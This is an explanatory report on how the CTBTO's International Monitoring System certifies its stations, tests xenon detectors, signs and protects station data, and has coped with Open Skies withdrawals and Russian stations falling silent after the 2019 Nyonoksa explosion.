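The CTBTO had certified 297 of its 337 stations and laboratories by 27 March 2019, according to its *International Monitoring System Global Overview* (2019). Another nine were installed, six were under construction and 25 were planned. In 2026 the CTBTO describes around 90 per cent of the facilities as up and running, which would be a little over 300, so the total has grown slowly since 2019.

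Equipment wears out, so certification can't be permanent. The Secretariat revalidates a seismic, hydroacoustic or infrasound station after any change that significantly affects its response to signals, its ability to detect events or the availability of its data. Bazarragchaa, Martysevich and colleagues explain in *Revalidation process for IMS waveform technologies stations* that the organisation's engineering section writes a report on the altered station's noise, calibration, data format settings and related databases, which a Certification Group then reviews.

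This rule works well for a new seismometer, which changes the recordings in ways that engineers can measure, but less well for software. If a host installed a program with a hidden function, and the station's response, detection and data availability stayed the same, the change would not meet the rule's description. The Open Skies rule on changed sensors is stricter on paper, but inspectors there would also find altered software hard to detect.

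Certifying each station avoids part of the gap in Open Skies type certification. Sandia tested only samples of each digitiser model, but the unit installed in each borehole then had to work as part of a complete station while the Secretariat's team was present.

### Four xenon detectors

The organisation could draw on decades of commercial experience with seismometers, but the machines it needed for noble gases had not yet been built. Laboratories had measured radioactive xenon since the 1940s, but they needed an expert to operate the equipment. The network needed 40 stations that could measure it automatically every day, often in remote places.

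Xenon matters because it can escape from an underground explosion even though the surrounding rock traps most of the radioactive debris. It doesn't react chemically, so it can pass through cracks and travel long distances. In *Ten Years of Development of Equipment for Measurement of Atmospheric Radioactive Xenon*, Auer, Kumberg and colleagues call the detection of xenon the most convincing evidence that North Korea's 2006 test was nuclear.

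The required sensitivity comes from a rough calculation. If the xenon from a one-kiloton underground explosion escapes, it might amount to 10^14 becquerels, or 10^14 radioactive decays a second. Stations are typically about 1,000 kilometres apart. By the time the gas has travelled that far, a cubic metre of air may hold anywhere between 10^-14 and 10^-18 of the total:

10^14 × 10^-14 = 1 becquerel, or 1,000 millibecquerels

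10^14 × 10^-18 = 0.0001 becquerels, or 0.1 millibecquerels

A detector that can find one millibecquerel covers most of this range but would miss the most diluted cases.

Laboratories in four countries developed machines to meet the requirement, all within a few years. Three of the countries had nuclear weapons.

| Design | Developer | How it collects xenon | How it measures xenon |
|---|---|---|---|
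| ARSA | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, United States | Charcoal cooled to about −100°C or lower | Electrons and gamma rays that arrive together |
| ARIX | Khlopin Radium Institute, Russia | Charcoal cooled to about −100°C or lower | Electrons and gamma rays that arrive together |
| SAUNA | FOI, the Swedish defence research agency | A larger amount of charcoal at about −5°C | Electrons and gamma rays that arrive together |
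| SPALAX | CEA, the French atomic energy commission | A membrane that concentrates the xenon, then uncooled charcoal | Gamma rays alone, with a very precise germanium detector |

The designs have different weaknesses. In the three that count electrons and gamma rays together, some xenon soaks into the detector's plastic, so about 5 per cent of a strong sample can remain and affect the next measurement. The operator has to measure and subtract this residue. SPALAX avoids the problem by holding its sample in aluminium, but it is less sensitive to two of the four forms of xenon, and its detector needs constant cooling. An error that affects one type of detector would therefore not necessarily affect the other.

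### The test in Freiburg

The Secretariat began the Noble Gas Equipment Test in 1999 and later expanded it into the International Noble Gas Experiment. From October 1999 to February 2001, the four machines ran side by side at Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection in Freiburg. The office was a good choice because it had its own xenon laboratory and had developed none of the four designs.

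The four machines measured the same outside air and produced more than 2,000 results. Staff also injected radioactive xenon into the air intakes or directly into the detectors, and the German laboratory remeasured some stored samples. According to Auer and colleagues, the machines agreed well with one another and with the laboratory, with an accuracy of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. They could detect between 0.1 and 1 millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre, so they all met the sensitivity requirement.

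The experiment also showed that a high ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 is not unique to nuclear explosions, contrary to what specialists had thought. In Freiburg they found ratios of nearly 10 in ordinary air, and another xenon ratio was consistent with a nuclear reactor starting up. If only one machine had been running, they might have suspected a fault.

### From prototypes to stations

Equipment that worked in a laboratory could still fail at a remote station, so in the next phase the developers installed and adjusted their machines in the field. They then handed the machines over to the station operators and the Secretariat, who ran each type for at least six months before the organisation installed more.

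SAUNA, SPALAX and ARIX entered the network. A Swedish company made SAUNA, a French one made SPALAX, and the Khlopin institute continued to supply ARIX. The American ARSA never became a commercial product, but SAUNA used ARSA's method of measuring the energies of both the electrons and the gamma rays. The Russian developers adopted the same method for a new version of ARIX after their original one proved poor at separating two of the xenon forms.

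All three designs could detect well under one millibecquerel, but they were unreliable. Between July 2004 and July 2008 the machines in the network were out of action for 25.9 per cent of their operating days, about five times what a 95 per cent uptime requirement would allow. The main causes in the early years were faults in detector cooling, gas processing and software. At Schauinsland, a mountain near Freiburg, a cooling failure stopped the SPALAX for more than ten months from April 2006. A compressor failed in 2008, and the wait for spare parts caused another long interruption.

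Auer and colleagues note that the network's maintenance arrangements were still incomplete and that the machines could meet the requirements for several months at a time. The first noble gas certifications came in 2010, 11 years after the test began. By April 2011 the organisation had installed 27 of the planned 40 systems and certified three.

### Agreement and accuracy

The long comparison at Schauinsland also showed that the German laboratory's results were systematically lower than those from SPALAX. When both measured the same weeks of air, the laboratory's results averaged 73 per cent of the SPALAX results. When the laboratory remeasured 37 stored SPALAX samples, its results averaged 81 per cent of the original results.

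The likely cause was the calculation of how much air each sample represented. A cubic metre of air contains 0.087 cubic centimetres of ordinary xenon, so:

volume of air (m³) = volume of xenon (cm³) / 0.087

concentration = radioactivity of the sample / volume of air

Suppose a sample has an activity of 100 millibecquerels. If one instrument measures 4.35 cubic centimetres of xenon, the calculated air volume is 50 cubic metres and the concentration is 2 millibecquerels per cubic metre. If another measures 5.4 cubic centimetres in the same sample, the calculated volume is about 62 cubic metres and the concentration is about 1.6. The second result is about 81 per cent of the first, although both instruments measured the same radioactivity.

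This error matters less for identifying a nuclear explosion than for estimating how much xenon it released. Analysts distinguish explosions from reactors largely by the ratios between different forms of xenon, and the air volume cancels out of a ratio between two concentrations from the same sample.

But the comparison could not show which measurement was right. *Xenon Laboratory Intercomparison Exercises Performed in 2012* (2013) describes a similar problem among laboratories, which fell into two groups whose results differed by about 30 per cent. Laboratories within each group agreed closely even though they used different techniques, so agreement among different kinds of instruments evidently does not guarantee that their results are right.

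The laboratories lacked a common reference sample, which made it harder to check whether instruments met a performance standard. Idaho National Laboratory and Seibersdorf Laboratories in Austria later produced separate samples of known concentration, and organisers used both in a 2014 comparison, according to *Radioxenon standards used in laboratory inter-comparisons*. By then, the network had been comparing xenon instruments for about 15 years.

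Developers qualify newer machines much as they did the first four, by running them beside an established one. *An intercomparison experiment between a SAUNA III and a SAUNA II system*, by Ringbom, Aldener and colleagues, compared 464 SAUNA III samples with 262 SAUNA II samples in Stockholm between February and June 2017. SAUNA III collected xenon more than five times as fast. Brander, Baur and colleagues (2022) reported on Xenon International, an American design that ran beside the SPALAX at Schauinsland from July 2021 to January 2022. They detected radioactive xenon in 473 of 719 samples.

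Real air from a well-studied site is a demanding test, and running the old and new machines in parallel helps analysts connect the old record with the new one. But developers who adjust a new machine to agree with an old one may copy the old machine's bias, so they still need the reference samples.

### Several suppliers or one joint design

The noble gas experiment is good evidence that several suppliers and common tests can replace joint design when the aim is to establish how well equipment performs. The four laboratories had to measure the same air and the same injected samples, but they could use different charcoal traps and detectors. A government could put forward its own laboratory's machine instead of accepting a rival's. Competition also produced better equipment, since the developers could adopt one another's methods.

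However, it produced less variety than one would expect from the four names, because three designs entered the network and two of them came to use the same kind of measurement. The seismic equipment also came from a narrow group of countries. The digitisers that Szekely and colleagues list as approved in 2007 were from Canada, France, the United States and Britain, and the seismometers they list as tested and deployed were from Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Neither list includes a Russian or Chinese product. One American laboratory had tested all the digitisers. A government that distrusted these countries could choose among several companies but would still depend on this fairly small group.

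Having few suppliers also makes repairs slow, as the wait for parts at Schauinsland showed. If a company stopped making its detector or its government banned exports, hosts might have to replace the whole machine and have the station revalidated.

The argument for several suppliers is weaker when it comes to hidden functions. A digitiser could pass every test at Sandia and still contain a program that replaces its recordings when a particular signal arrives. Testing a second manufacturer's digitiser would not reveal that program.

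Using equipment from different manufacturers limits the damage a corrupt one could do, because it could falsify records only at the stations it supplies. This protection works well for seismic events but less well for xenon, because a thin plume might pass over only one station.

A xenon station has another safeguard, since a second laboratory can measure the gas again with different equipment. But xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.24 days, so only about 16 per cent remains after two weeks. Xenon-135 falls to about the same proportion in a single day, which can leave the second laboratory with fewer isotope ratios to check. The host's operator also has the sample first and could substitute ordinary air before anyone else saw it.

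A seismometer or air sampler in a remote place can collect little secret information, so the host country has less to fear from a hidden function in the equipment. This is partly why the test-ban network could rely on performance tests.

A joint design would have given both sides more protection against hidden functions, because their engineers could have studied the circuits and software before anyone built the device. They would still have had to show that the unit in the borehole matched the design they had approved.

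## How station data are signed and protected against tampering

Certification shows that a station met its requirements while the Secretariat's team was there. Most of the time after that, staff in Vienna have only the data and the station's automatic reports on its own condition. Sandia National Laboratories' 2014 slides, *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)*, describe two kinds of protection for this period. Signatures, locks and authenticated commands protect the equipment and the data stream, and analysts compare each recording with the station's usual background noise and with recordings from other stations.

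### Ten seconds of ground motion

Consider a station with one seismometer that measures movement in three directions. The digitiser samples each direction at least 40 times a second, and a frame of data may cover up to ten seconds. A 2017 poster by CTBTO staff lists 24 bits, or three bytes, as the required size of each sample. Before compression, a frame therefore holds:

3 directions × 40 samples × 10 seconds × 3 bytes = 3,600 bytes

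The digitiser stamps the samples with the time from navigation satellites. The station also adds status information, which according to Coyne and colleagues includes whether the clock is synchronised, whether a calibration signal is running, and whether the vault or borehole is open.

Next, a security token signs the frame. The token is a small card that stores the private key and does the signing itself. The frame first goes through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint h is 32 bytes long and changes completely if a single bit of the frame changes. The token then signs h with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which produces two numbers:

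r = the x-coordinate of k·G

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

- d is the private key.
- k is a random number that the token draws afresh for each signature.
- G is a publicly agreed point on a curve, and n is the number of different points that repeated addition of G produces.

The public key is the point Q = d·G. Anyone who has Q can check that r and s are a valid signature for the frame, but no current computer can calculate d from Q. On the usual 256-bit curve, the signature is 64 bytes, less than 2 per cent of the frame.

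The token must use a new random number k for each frame. If it used the same k for two frames, anyone could solve the two equations for s to find k and d, and forge the station's data from then on. This risk is one reason Sandia's slides also cite FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. The free choice of k also makes possible the hidden channel that worried Simmons, so the host has to trust the token's maker even though the host's own staff operate the token.

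Signatures protect data only from the point of signing. The *CD1.1 User Manual* (2010) from Guralp Systems, a British maker of digitisers, describes two places where signing can happen. The digitiser's software can sign each channel's part of the frame as it produces it, and the program that sends the data can sign the whole frame. According to Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, more than 100 sites use the Secretariat's own program, the Standard Station Interface, to collect, sign, store and send the digitiser's output. If that program runs on a separate computer and the digitiser does not sign, the cable between them carries unsigned data. This hardly matters if both are in the same locked vault, but matters more if the computer is in a building some distance from the borehole.

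A frame with both signatures only superficially resembles Simmons's scheme. The station's operator sets up both keys, whereas in Simmons's scheme the host and the monitoring party each sign with their own key.

The signed frame travels to Vienna over the Global Communications Infrastructure, the organisation's secure network. The station must keep a copy for seven days in case the link fails. According to the CTBTO poster, the Secretariat's program has a buffer of at least 14 days. At the International Data Centre, a computer finds the public key that matches the key number in the frame and uses it to check the signature. If the check fails, the centre does not use the frame to detect events.

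The centre archives the data, and members obtain them through what CTBTO's *International Data Centre* calls a secure signatory account. The signature stays attached to the frame, so a national data centre can check for itself that the recording has not been altered, without relying on Vienna's check. *Secure Data Communication for Nuclear Monitoring at the Swedish NDC*, by Grumer, Olsson and Popa, describes how Sweden's centre receives the data through the CTBTO's private network connection on an intermediate server in an isolated part of its own network. This isolation protects Sweden's computers from the connection.

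The centre leaves frames with bad signatures out of event detection, so a signing fault has much the same effect as a power cut. A host could exploit this by letting a certificate lapse at a convenient moment and blaming an administrative mistake. The data would still reach Vienna, so analysts could examine them by hand, but nobody could verify that they were authentic. No public figure seems to exist for the share of data that arrives correctly signed. Such a figure would be useful because a station could meet its 98 per cent availability target while a good part of its data failed the signature check.

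### Making, replacing and revoking keys

The token generates a private key and a matching public key internally, and the private key never leaves it. An operator sends the public key to a certificate authority through the Secretariat's secure portal. The authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to this station. The certificates go into a directory where Vienna and the national data centres can look them up. This system is called a public key infrastructure (PKI).

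The operators usually work for the institution that runs the station, and their governments nominate them. In April 2026 they could attend CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a three-day course in Vienna and nearby Seibersdorf. It covered how to generate keys, request certificates and install them on digitisers from three manufacturers.

A key can be replaced without interrupting the data. On the token that Guralp Systems describes, the operator generates the new key pair in an inactive slot while the old key continues to sign. The new key usually comes into use after the receiver has installed its certificate. If a token is lost or someone may have misused it, the authority can put its certificate on a revocation list so that recipients stop accepting the key. The list also records the dates between which each certificate was valid,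 so recipients can still accept a recording signed before the revocation.

Nobody can copy the key out of the token, so a host cannot do what Simmons feared and disown its data by publishing the key. However, Guralp Systems' *CMG-DCM User Manual* covers some units that came without a token and sign with ordinary software instead. A key held in software is much easier to copy, so a test-ban station should not rely on one.

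The signing key cannot be extracted from the token, but whoever controls the token's input can have it sign a false recording. The host's staff have the token in their building, so the system relies on other safeguards to keep them from feeding it anything other than the seismometer's output.

A corrupt certificate authority could certify its own key under a station's name and use it to sign forged data. The host could produce the key it had actually submitted, but other governments would have to decide whom to believe. In 1996, before the network existed, Draelos, a Sandia engineer, recommended in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* that several parties share the trust in key management. A year later, Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a design that used methods from commercial systems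 to divide trust. The arrangement in the 2014 slides divides trust to some extent, since the operator makes the key and the authority has to approve it. But the slides mention only one authority, and no second party that has to agree before that authority issues a certificate.

### Why the members do not share secret keys

Secret-key authenticators are faster and need no certificates. They would suit a network in which everyone trusted the one organisation that collected the data. But the test-ban treaty has 187 signatories, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and any of them may want to check a recording independently.

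If all the signatories had the same secret key for a station, any of them could forge its data. Giving each signatory a separate secret key for each of the 321 stations would prevent that, but it would require:

187 signatories × 321 stations = 60,027 keys

Without public-key signatures, each frame would need 187 authenticators, one for each government. At 32 bytes each, these would total 5,984 bytes, more than the 3,600 bytes of measurements, and a government still could not use its authenticator to prove to another that the data were genuine. With public-key signatures, a station needs one key pair for each token, and each frame needs one 64-byte signature that everyone can check.

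The balance is different during an on-site inspection, when inspectors from a single organisation send readings to its own server. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, a 2025 conference poster from a Moscow university, Mukhortova and Afonin recommend shared keys for large volumes of routine inspection data and signatures for critical evidence. They also discuss signatures that only chosen recipients can check, which could let the organisation and the inspected state confirm a reading without giving outsiders proof that it is genuine. That might make a nervous state more willing to admit inspectors, but a monitoring station's data are supposed to convince as many governments as possible.

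### Locks, switches and commands

Since a token will sign whatever it receives, the equipment around it needs physical protection. According to the Sandia slides, stations keep their equipment together in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch. Seismic and other waveform stations report the switch's position continuously in the data stream, while radionuclide stations send a message when it changes. Staff in Vienna monitor both.

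Continuous reporting is better where the link allows it, because missing frames show when a waveform station's reports have stopped. If somebody blocks the single message that a radionuclide station sends when a door is opened, staff in Vienna might assume the door stayed shut, unless a gap in the message numbers reveals the loss.

The data format can carry more detail. Guralp Systems lists separate warnings for an open digitiser, an open vault door, a broken seal and equipment that has moved, as well as for power faults. On its equipment, however, the operator has to enable each alarm line and choose which warning it triggers. A station's door switch could therefore work but trigger no warning. The simplest test is for a visitor to open the door and check whether a warning reaches Vienna.

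An alarm also needs interpretation, because technicians have to open vaults to do their work. According to CTBTO, more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, either remotely or on site. Staff in Vienna have to compare the alarms with the maintenance records and ask about those that don't match. They can learn from an alarm when somebody opened the vault, but not what that person did inside. The host can enter whenever it likes, so a useful response to an unexplained entry would be a new calibration or a visit.

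Stations also receive commands, and a false command could do as much harm as false data. For example, a calibration command feeds a known signal into the instrument, and that signal could hide a small tremor that arrived at the same time. At a radionuclide station, the Secretariat can ask for a measurement of the detector's own background or for a blank spectrum, taken without a sample. It can also send commands that manage keys. The Secretariat authorises all these "core commands" and signs them to the same standard as the data. The station must verify every remote command, including remote login sessions, before acting on it.

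Command authentication also protects the host country. A computer on its territory accepts instructions from abroad, and the signatures assure the host that these come from the Secretariat and not from a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the network. The signatures do not limit what the Secretariat itself could order, but a short list of permitted commands helps to do so, as does following Draelos's advice to limit the network services that a station offers.

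### What a valid signature cannot reveal

The table matches five faults or deceptions to the layer most likely to expose each.

| Fault or deception | Does the signature check reveal it? | Layer most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the data on the way to Vienna | Yes | Signature check |
| Someone opens the vault | No, though the signature protects the alarm on its way to Vienna | Intrusion switch |
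| Someone signs false data with the real key | **No** | Comparison with other stations |
| Someone replaces the sensor | **No** | Intrusion switch, calibration, or a change in background noise |
| Someone feeds in a false signal before the digitiser | **No** | Comparison with other stations and with background noise |

Signatures deal with most threats to the data after signing. The sensor's physical security is the weak point, especially at an array, where instruments may be spread over many square kilometres of countryside.

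Background noise gives analysts one way to check a sensor from a distance. Every site has its own pattern of vibration from ocean waves, wind and human activity. If someone replaced a seismometer with one that was half as sensitive and did not correct the station's settings, the recorded movements would shrink by half. The requirements allow an error of 5 per cent in amplitude. The noise power would fall to a quarter, or by about six decibels, across the whole frequency range. A change in the weather would affect some frequencies much more than others, so a sudden uniform drop suggests that the equipment has changed, which calibration can confirm.

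A careful host could correct the settings or reduce the sensitivity slowly. Distant earthquakes make that harder because they are a calibration signal no host controls. If a station's recordings of these earthquakes weaken over several months but its neighbours' recordings of the same earthquakes do not, the local ground is unlikely to be the cause.

Earthquakes also expose a recording of a quiet day that a host plays into the digitiser. The first waves from an earthquake some 6,700 kilometres away arrive after about ten minutes. Once other stations have established where and when the earthquake happened, analysts can predict the arrival at the suspect station:

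expected arrival = time of the earthquake + travel time over that distance

If a forger replays last Tuesday's recording, the data will show that day's earthquakes instead of today's. To avoid this, the forger would have to add the right earthquakes at the right strength as they occurred, without making the station miss its five-minute limit for delivering data.

Data from an array are harder still to forge. Thirty of the 50 primary seismic stations are arrays, and new ones need at least nine short-period sensors. If two sensors are three kilometres apart and a wave travels from one to the other at 15 kilometres a second, it reaches the second 0.2 seconds after the first. The clocks in an array must agree to within a millisecond, so false signals with the wrong delays would be detectable. A forger would need to control every sensor, or the point where their data are collected.

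The most dangerous falsification would keep the real recording and remove only the tremor from a nearby explosion. The background noise and the distant earthquakes would then look normal. Only other stations could reveal the deception, and whether they did would depend on the size of the explosion. If m other stations each have a chance p of recording it, and their chances are independent, then:

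chance that none of them records it = (1 − p)^m

If five stations each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting an explosion, all five miss it about 17 per cent of the time. If the explosion is so small that each station has only a 5 per cent chance, all five miss it 77 per cent of the time. The network performs slightly worse than these figures suggest, because one faint recording may not be enough to locate an explosion.

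Comparison therefore works best for explosions that the network could detect without the host's station. A station close to a test site is most valuable for explosions too small for distant stations to record, but those are also the explosions for which it is least protected against tampering by its host. National seismometers just across the border and satellites that spot unusual activity at a test site can narrow this gap.

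### From the first designs to working stations

Much of this system follows proposals that Sandia's engineers made before the network existed. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* describes a treaty data authentication module that they had developed by 1992, based on the American Digital Signature Standard. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* considered signing data at various points in the network, or not at all, and recommended signing at all critical stations. Draelos wanted public-key authentication for both data and commands, tamper protection for the sensors, and short-term storage at the stations. The network adopted all of these measures.

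It was less clear whom the engineers were defending against. *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats* (1996) reported that nobody had stated which threats the system should address and that there might be no consensus on its security requirements. Draelos likewise listed agreement on a threat model and a trust model as unfinished work. The answer affects the whole design. Having the host's staff hold the token and generate the keys makes sense if the main danger is an outsider on the communications line, but it is an odd choice if the main danger is the host. The resulting network is strong against outsiders and relies on switches and other countries' stations to restrain the host.

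Draelos also worried that the data centre in Vienna could become a single point of failure, and suggested that national data centres back up its archiving and distribution of data. National centres can produce their own lists of events as long as the data remain intact, and a signed frame from a backup archive is as trustworthy as one from Vienna.

Engineers then tested signing on real equipment. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* summarises trials of hardware authentication in a new system and an existing one. The trials on existing equipment mattered because many stations were older than the treaty. Radionuclide stations needed a different method because they send their results by email. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) reports that Sandia used S/MIME, a standard for signed email, on an American air sampler. A data centre verified the signed messages,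 sent authenticated commands back, and ordered the sampler to change its key pair.

### Replacing the algorithms

A signature method that is safe when a station opens may become unsafe during the station's lifetime. The Secretariat adopted the Digital Signature Standard in 1999, and stations used its DSA algorithm with keys of up to 1,024 bits and the SHA-1 hash function. Researchers later found weaknesses in SHA-1, and 1,024-bit keys no longer left an adequate safety margin, so the Secretariat proposed a staged move to a newer algorithm, ECDSA.

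The move to ECDSA took a long time. Sandia's slides listed ECDSA as the method in 2014, but the 2017 CTBTO poster described it as still pending in the Secretariat's station software. Miljanovic and colleagues report successful tests in 2018 at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. The existing tokens could run the new algorithm after a software or firmware update.

In August 2017 the maker of the preferred token announced that it would stop production, with the last stock available by mid-September. The Secretariat added support for a card that cost 56 euros, compared with more than 1,000 for the old model, and tested it at Freyung in Germany. The Secretariat was lucky to find a cheaper replacement, but a network that needs the same component at hundreds of remote sites should not depend on one company's product range. Miljanovic and colleagues also reported that the handling of keys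 and certificates had "known technical shortcomings" and often caused trouble when staff set up stations.

Quantum computers will probably force another change. A large enough one could calculate a private ECDSA key from the public key, though nobody has built one yet. NIST, the American standards institute, will begin to phase out current signature algorithms after 2030, according to a trade-press report, The Quantum Insider's *SignQuantum Launches Quantum-Resistant Add-On to Protect Digitally Signed Documents* (2025). One replacement is ML-DSA, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *The Qey* (Mitra and Sethuraman, 2025) tested ML-DSA in FIDO2, a system for logging in with small security devices that resemble a station's token.

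Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. In Ascertia's test of its own software, *Post Quantum Cryptography in ADSS Server Performance Benchmarks*, a server produced 206 signatures a second with ECDSA and 198 with the smallest version of ML-DSA. The figures are so close that the server probably spent most of its time on work other than computing the signatures. A token is much slower than a server, but it has ten seconds to sign each frame.

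The size of the signatures is more awkward. An ML-DSA signature in that test took up 2,420 bytes, nearly 38 times as much as the 64 bytes of ECDSA. If a digitiser signed each channel separately, every ten seconds, the signature would be twice as large as the 1,200 bytes of measurements it protected. Over a day this comes to:

2,420 bytes × 8,640 frames = about 21 megabytes for each channel

An array with 25 channels would send more than 500 megabytes of signatures a day. An office connection could easily carry that, but Miljanovic and colleagues describe the link to stations as short of bandwidth. A station could send less data by signing one frame for all its channels. But it could then sign only after the data from the separate sensors had come together, which would leave more of the path from the seismometer unprotected.

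The test-ban network has more time to prepare for quantum computers than systems that send secrets. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and read it once a quantum computer is available, but nobody can use a future computer to change a frame that was checked in Vienna in 2026. A host could still dispute old recordings by claiming that someone had later forged both the data and the signature. The best answer to that claim would be matching copies that several national data centres had stored when the data first arrived.

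## What happened when states withdrew or stopped sending data

A government that no longer wants foreign monitoring can leave the treaty or have its technicians stop sending data, without forging a signature or blurring a camera. Governments have withdrawn from treaties and stopped sending data even after other states had accepted the monitoring equipment.

### The withdrawals from Open Skies

President Trump said in October 2019 that he intended to take the United States out of Open Skies, according to SWP (2020). The government gave formal notice on 22 May 2020, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

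Most of the American reasons for withdrawing concerned where Russia let aircraft fly. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its exclave between Poland and Lithuania. It also kept aircraft ten kilometres from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, the distance the treaty requires from the border of a state that isn't a member. Russia recognises these two breakaway regions as states, while the United States regards them as part of Georgia. Janes (2020) also mentions a dispute over a refuelling airfield in occupied Crimea, where landing on Russian terms could have looked like accepting the annexation. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*, a legal summary, adds that Russia refused a joint American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise in 2019.

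Better cameras or stricter inspections could not have settled any of these disputes. The complaint most closely related to the equipment came from Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports his allegation that Moscow "appears" to use the flights in support of an aggressive military doctrine. But he was objecting to Russia's alleged use of photographs it was entitled to take.

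Russia's reasons had more to do with data. Most of the remaining members were American allies. They could photograph Russia and pass the pictures to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Russia therefore wanted written guarantees that the allies would not share the data or close the airspace over American bases in Europe.

In November 2020 Russia proposed that the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC) explicitly ban data transfers to non-members, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). (SIPRI dates a Russian draft decision to 11 December.) The other members agreed to discuss the proposal on 25 January 2021, but just before Christmas Russia demanded that they accept it in legally binding form by 1 January. On 15 January Russia announced that it would begin to withdraw. At a conference of members that July, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov again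 gave the missing guarantees on data and flights as the reasons, TASS reported. Russia left the treaty on 18 December.

Russia's worry was reasonable. Seals and supervised copying protect images until each side has its copy, but after that only a promise stops an ally from forwarding them. The deadline is harder to defend, because it fell more than three weeks before the meeting where members were due to discuss the matter. Russia had also stopped its own observation flights by then. According to SIPRI, Russia's Covid-19 quarantine rules for foreign inspectors in effect ruled out timely flights over its territory. A state can easily block a procedure that depends on visiting experts by restricting their entry.

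The withdrawals left the United States and Russia with specialised aircraft they no longer needed for treaty flights. The United States might dispose of its OC-135s, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020). Fiorenza (2021) noted in Janes that Russia no longer needed the Tu-214ON for treaty flights, little more than two years after the dispute over the aircraft's certification. Certification gives an aircraft the right to fly over other treaty members, so it is of very little use to a state that has left.

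The Russian foreign ministry said that Belarus would leave too, because the treaty counted the two countries as one group, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*, but Belarus stayed. The remaining members still inspect one another's aircraft and conduct flights, such as Romania's planned flight over Bosnia in September 2026. But they can no longer fly over Russia, the territory that many of them most wanted to observe. In 2014 Ukraine invited special flights to help monitor activity along its border with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ukraine could issue the same invitation today, but Russia no longer has to accept a flight on its side of the border.

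### The silent stations in Russia

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed at least five nuclear engineers during a rocket test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said the test involved "isotope power sources". Outside analysts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

Two days later, the nearest radionuclide stations in the test-ban network, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. Russian officials told the CTBTO that they had "communication and network issues", according to The Independent. Two more stations stopped transmitting after 13 August. A University of Vienna (2019) log of the accident lists them as Bilibino and Zalesovo. Russia had seven working radionuclide stations at the time, so more than half had stopped sending data to Vienna.

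The timing looked suspicious. Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) reported that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, had published a simulation in which a plume from the explosion reached Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August. The operator also had a conflict of interest. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reported that the Defence Ministry ran the stations and had also conducted the missile test.

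Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) asked how likely such a coincidence was. A rough calculation gives an idea. Suppose each of the seven stations is offline 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent. The chance that at least four are offline on a given day is then:

35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ + smaller terms for five, six and seven stations ≈ 0.0002

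That is about one day in 5,000, or one day in 14 years, so four unrelated breakdowns are a poor explanation. But the calculation does not show whether someone ordered the stations switched off or an innocent fault affected them all, such as a failure in a shared communications link.

Other stations could still show that something had exploded. On 10 August the CTBTO said four of its stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, told reporters that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data.

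He was right about the event, but seismic and sound recordings do not show what kind of device was involved. Radioactive particles can, because a reactor produces short-lived fission products that a simple isotope power source does not. Russia could therefore admit the accident and still have a motive to withhold the particle data. If Russia was trying to hide the type of device, it had limited success, because by 26 August the University of Vienna's log cited fission isotopes that pointed to a reactor accident.

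At least one of the four stations was transmitting again by 20 August, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). The data a station sends after an outage can help explain the cause. If only the communications link failed, the station should have kept collecting air and be able to send the missing measurements. If somebody switched off the sampler, it will have no samples for those days. A complete set of late results would be reassuring but not conclusive, since only the host had access to the samples in the meantime.

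The explosion was not a nuclear test, so the gap in the data could not have hidden a breach of the test ban, but it may have hidden a weapons programme that Russia was entitled to keep secret. A host can have a strong reason to interrupt monitoring even when it is complying with the treaty.

### What a host owes before entry into force

The test-ban treaty's detailed duties for host states, such as operating stations to agreed standards, are not binding until it enters into force. An analyst who had worked with the CTBTO told an academic journal that China, like other signatories, "has no legal obligation to provide data to anybody", the South China Morning Post reported.

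Signing does create a more general duty. In Chernenko's interview, Robert Floyd, the current head of the CTBTO, said that a country that signs already commits itself to the treaty's aims, and that 188 states have therefore undertaken not to test. It would be hard to argue that a country breaches that commitment when its air sampler sends no data for a few days. Certification establishes that a station can produce good data, but the host still decides every day whether to send them. Facility agreements can add practical obligations, but neither they nor certification lets the staff in Vienna make a government reconnect a station.

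Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 shows how loosely legal status and data are connected. The four stations had gone silent before the withdrawal, while Russia's ratification still stood. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that the withdrawal restored the balance with the United States, which has never ratified, and that Russia still has all the rights and obligations of a party, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026). Russia kept its stations running and completed its part of the network in December 2023, soon after the withdrawal, when the last of its 32 facilities passed certification. Floyd visited that station in early 2026 and praised the Russian operators.

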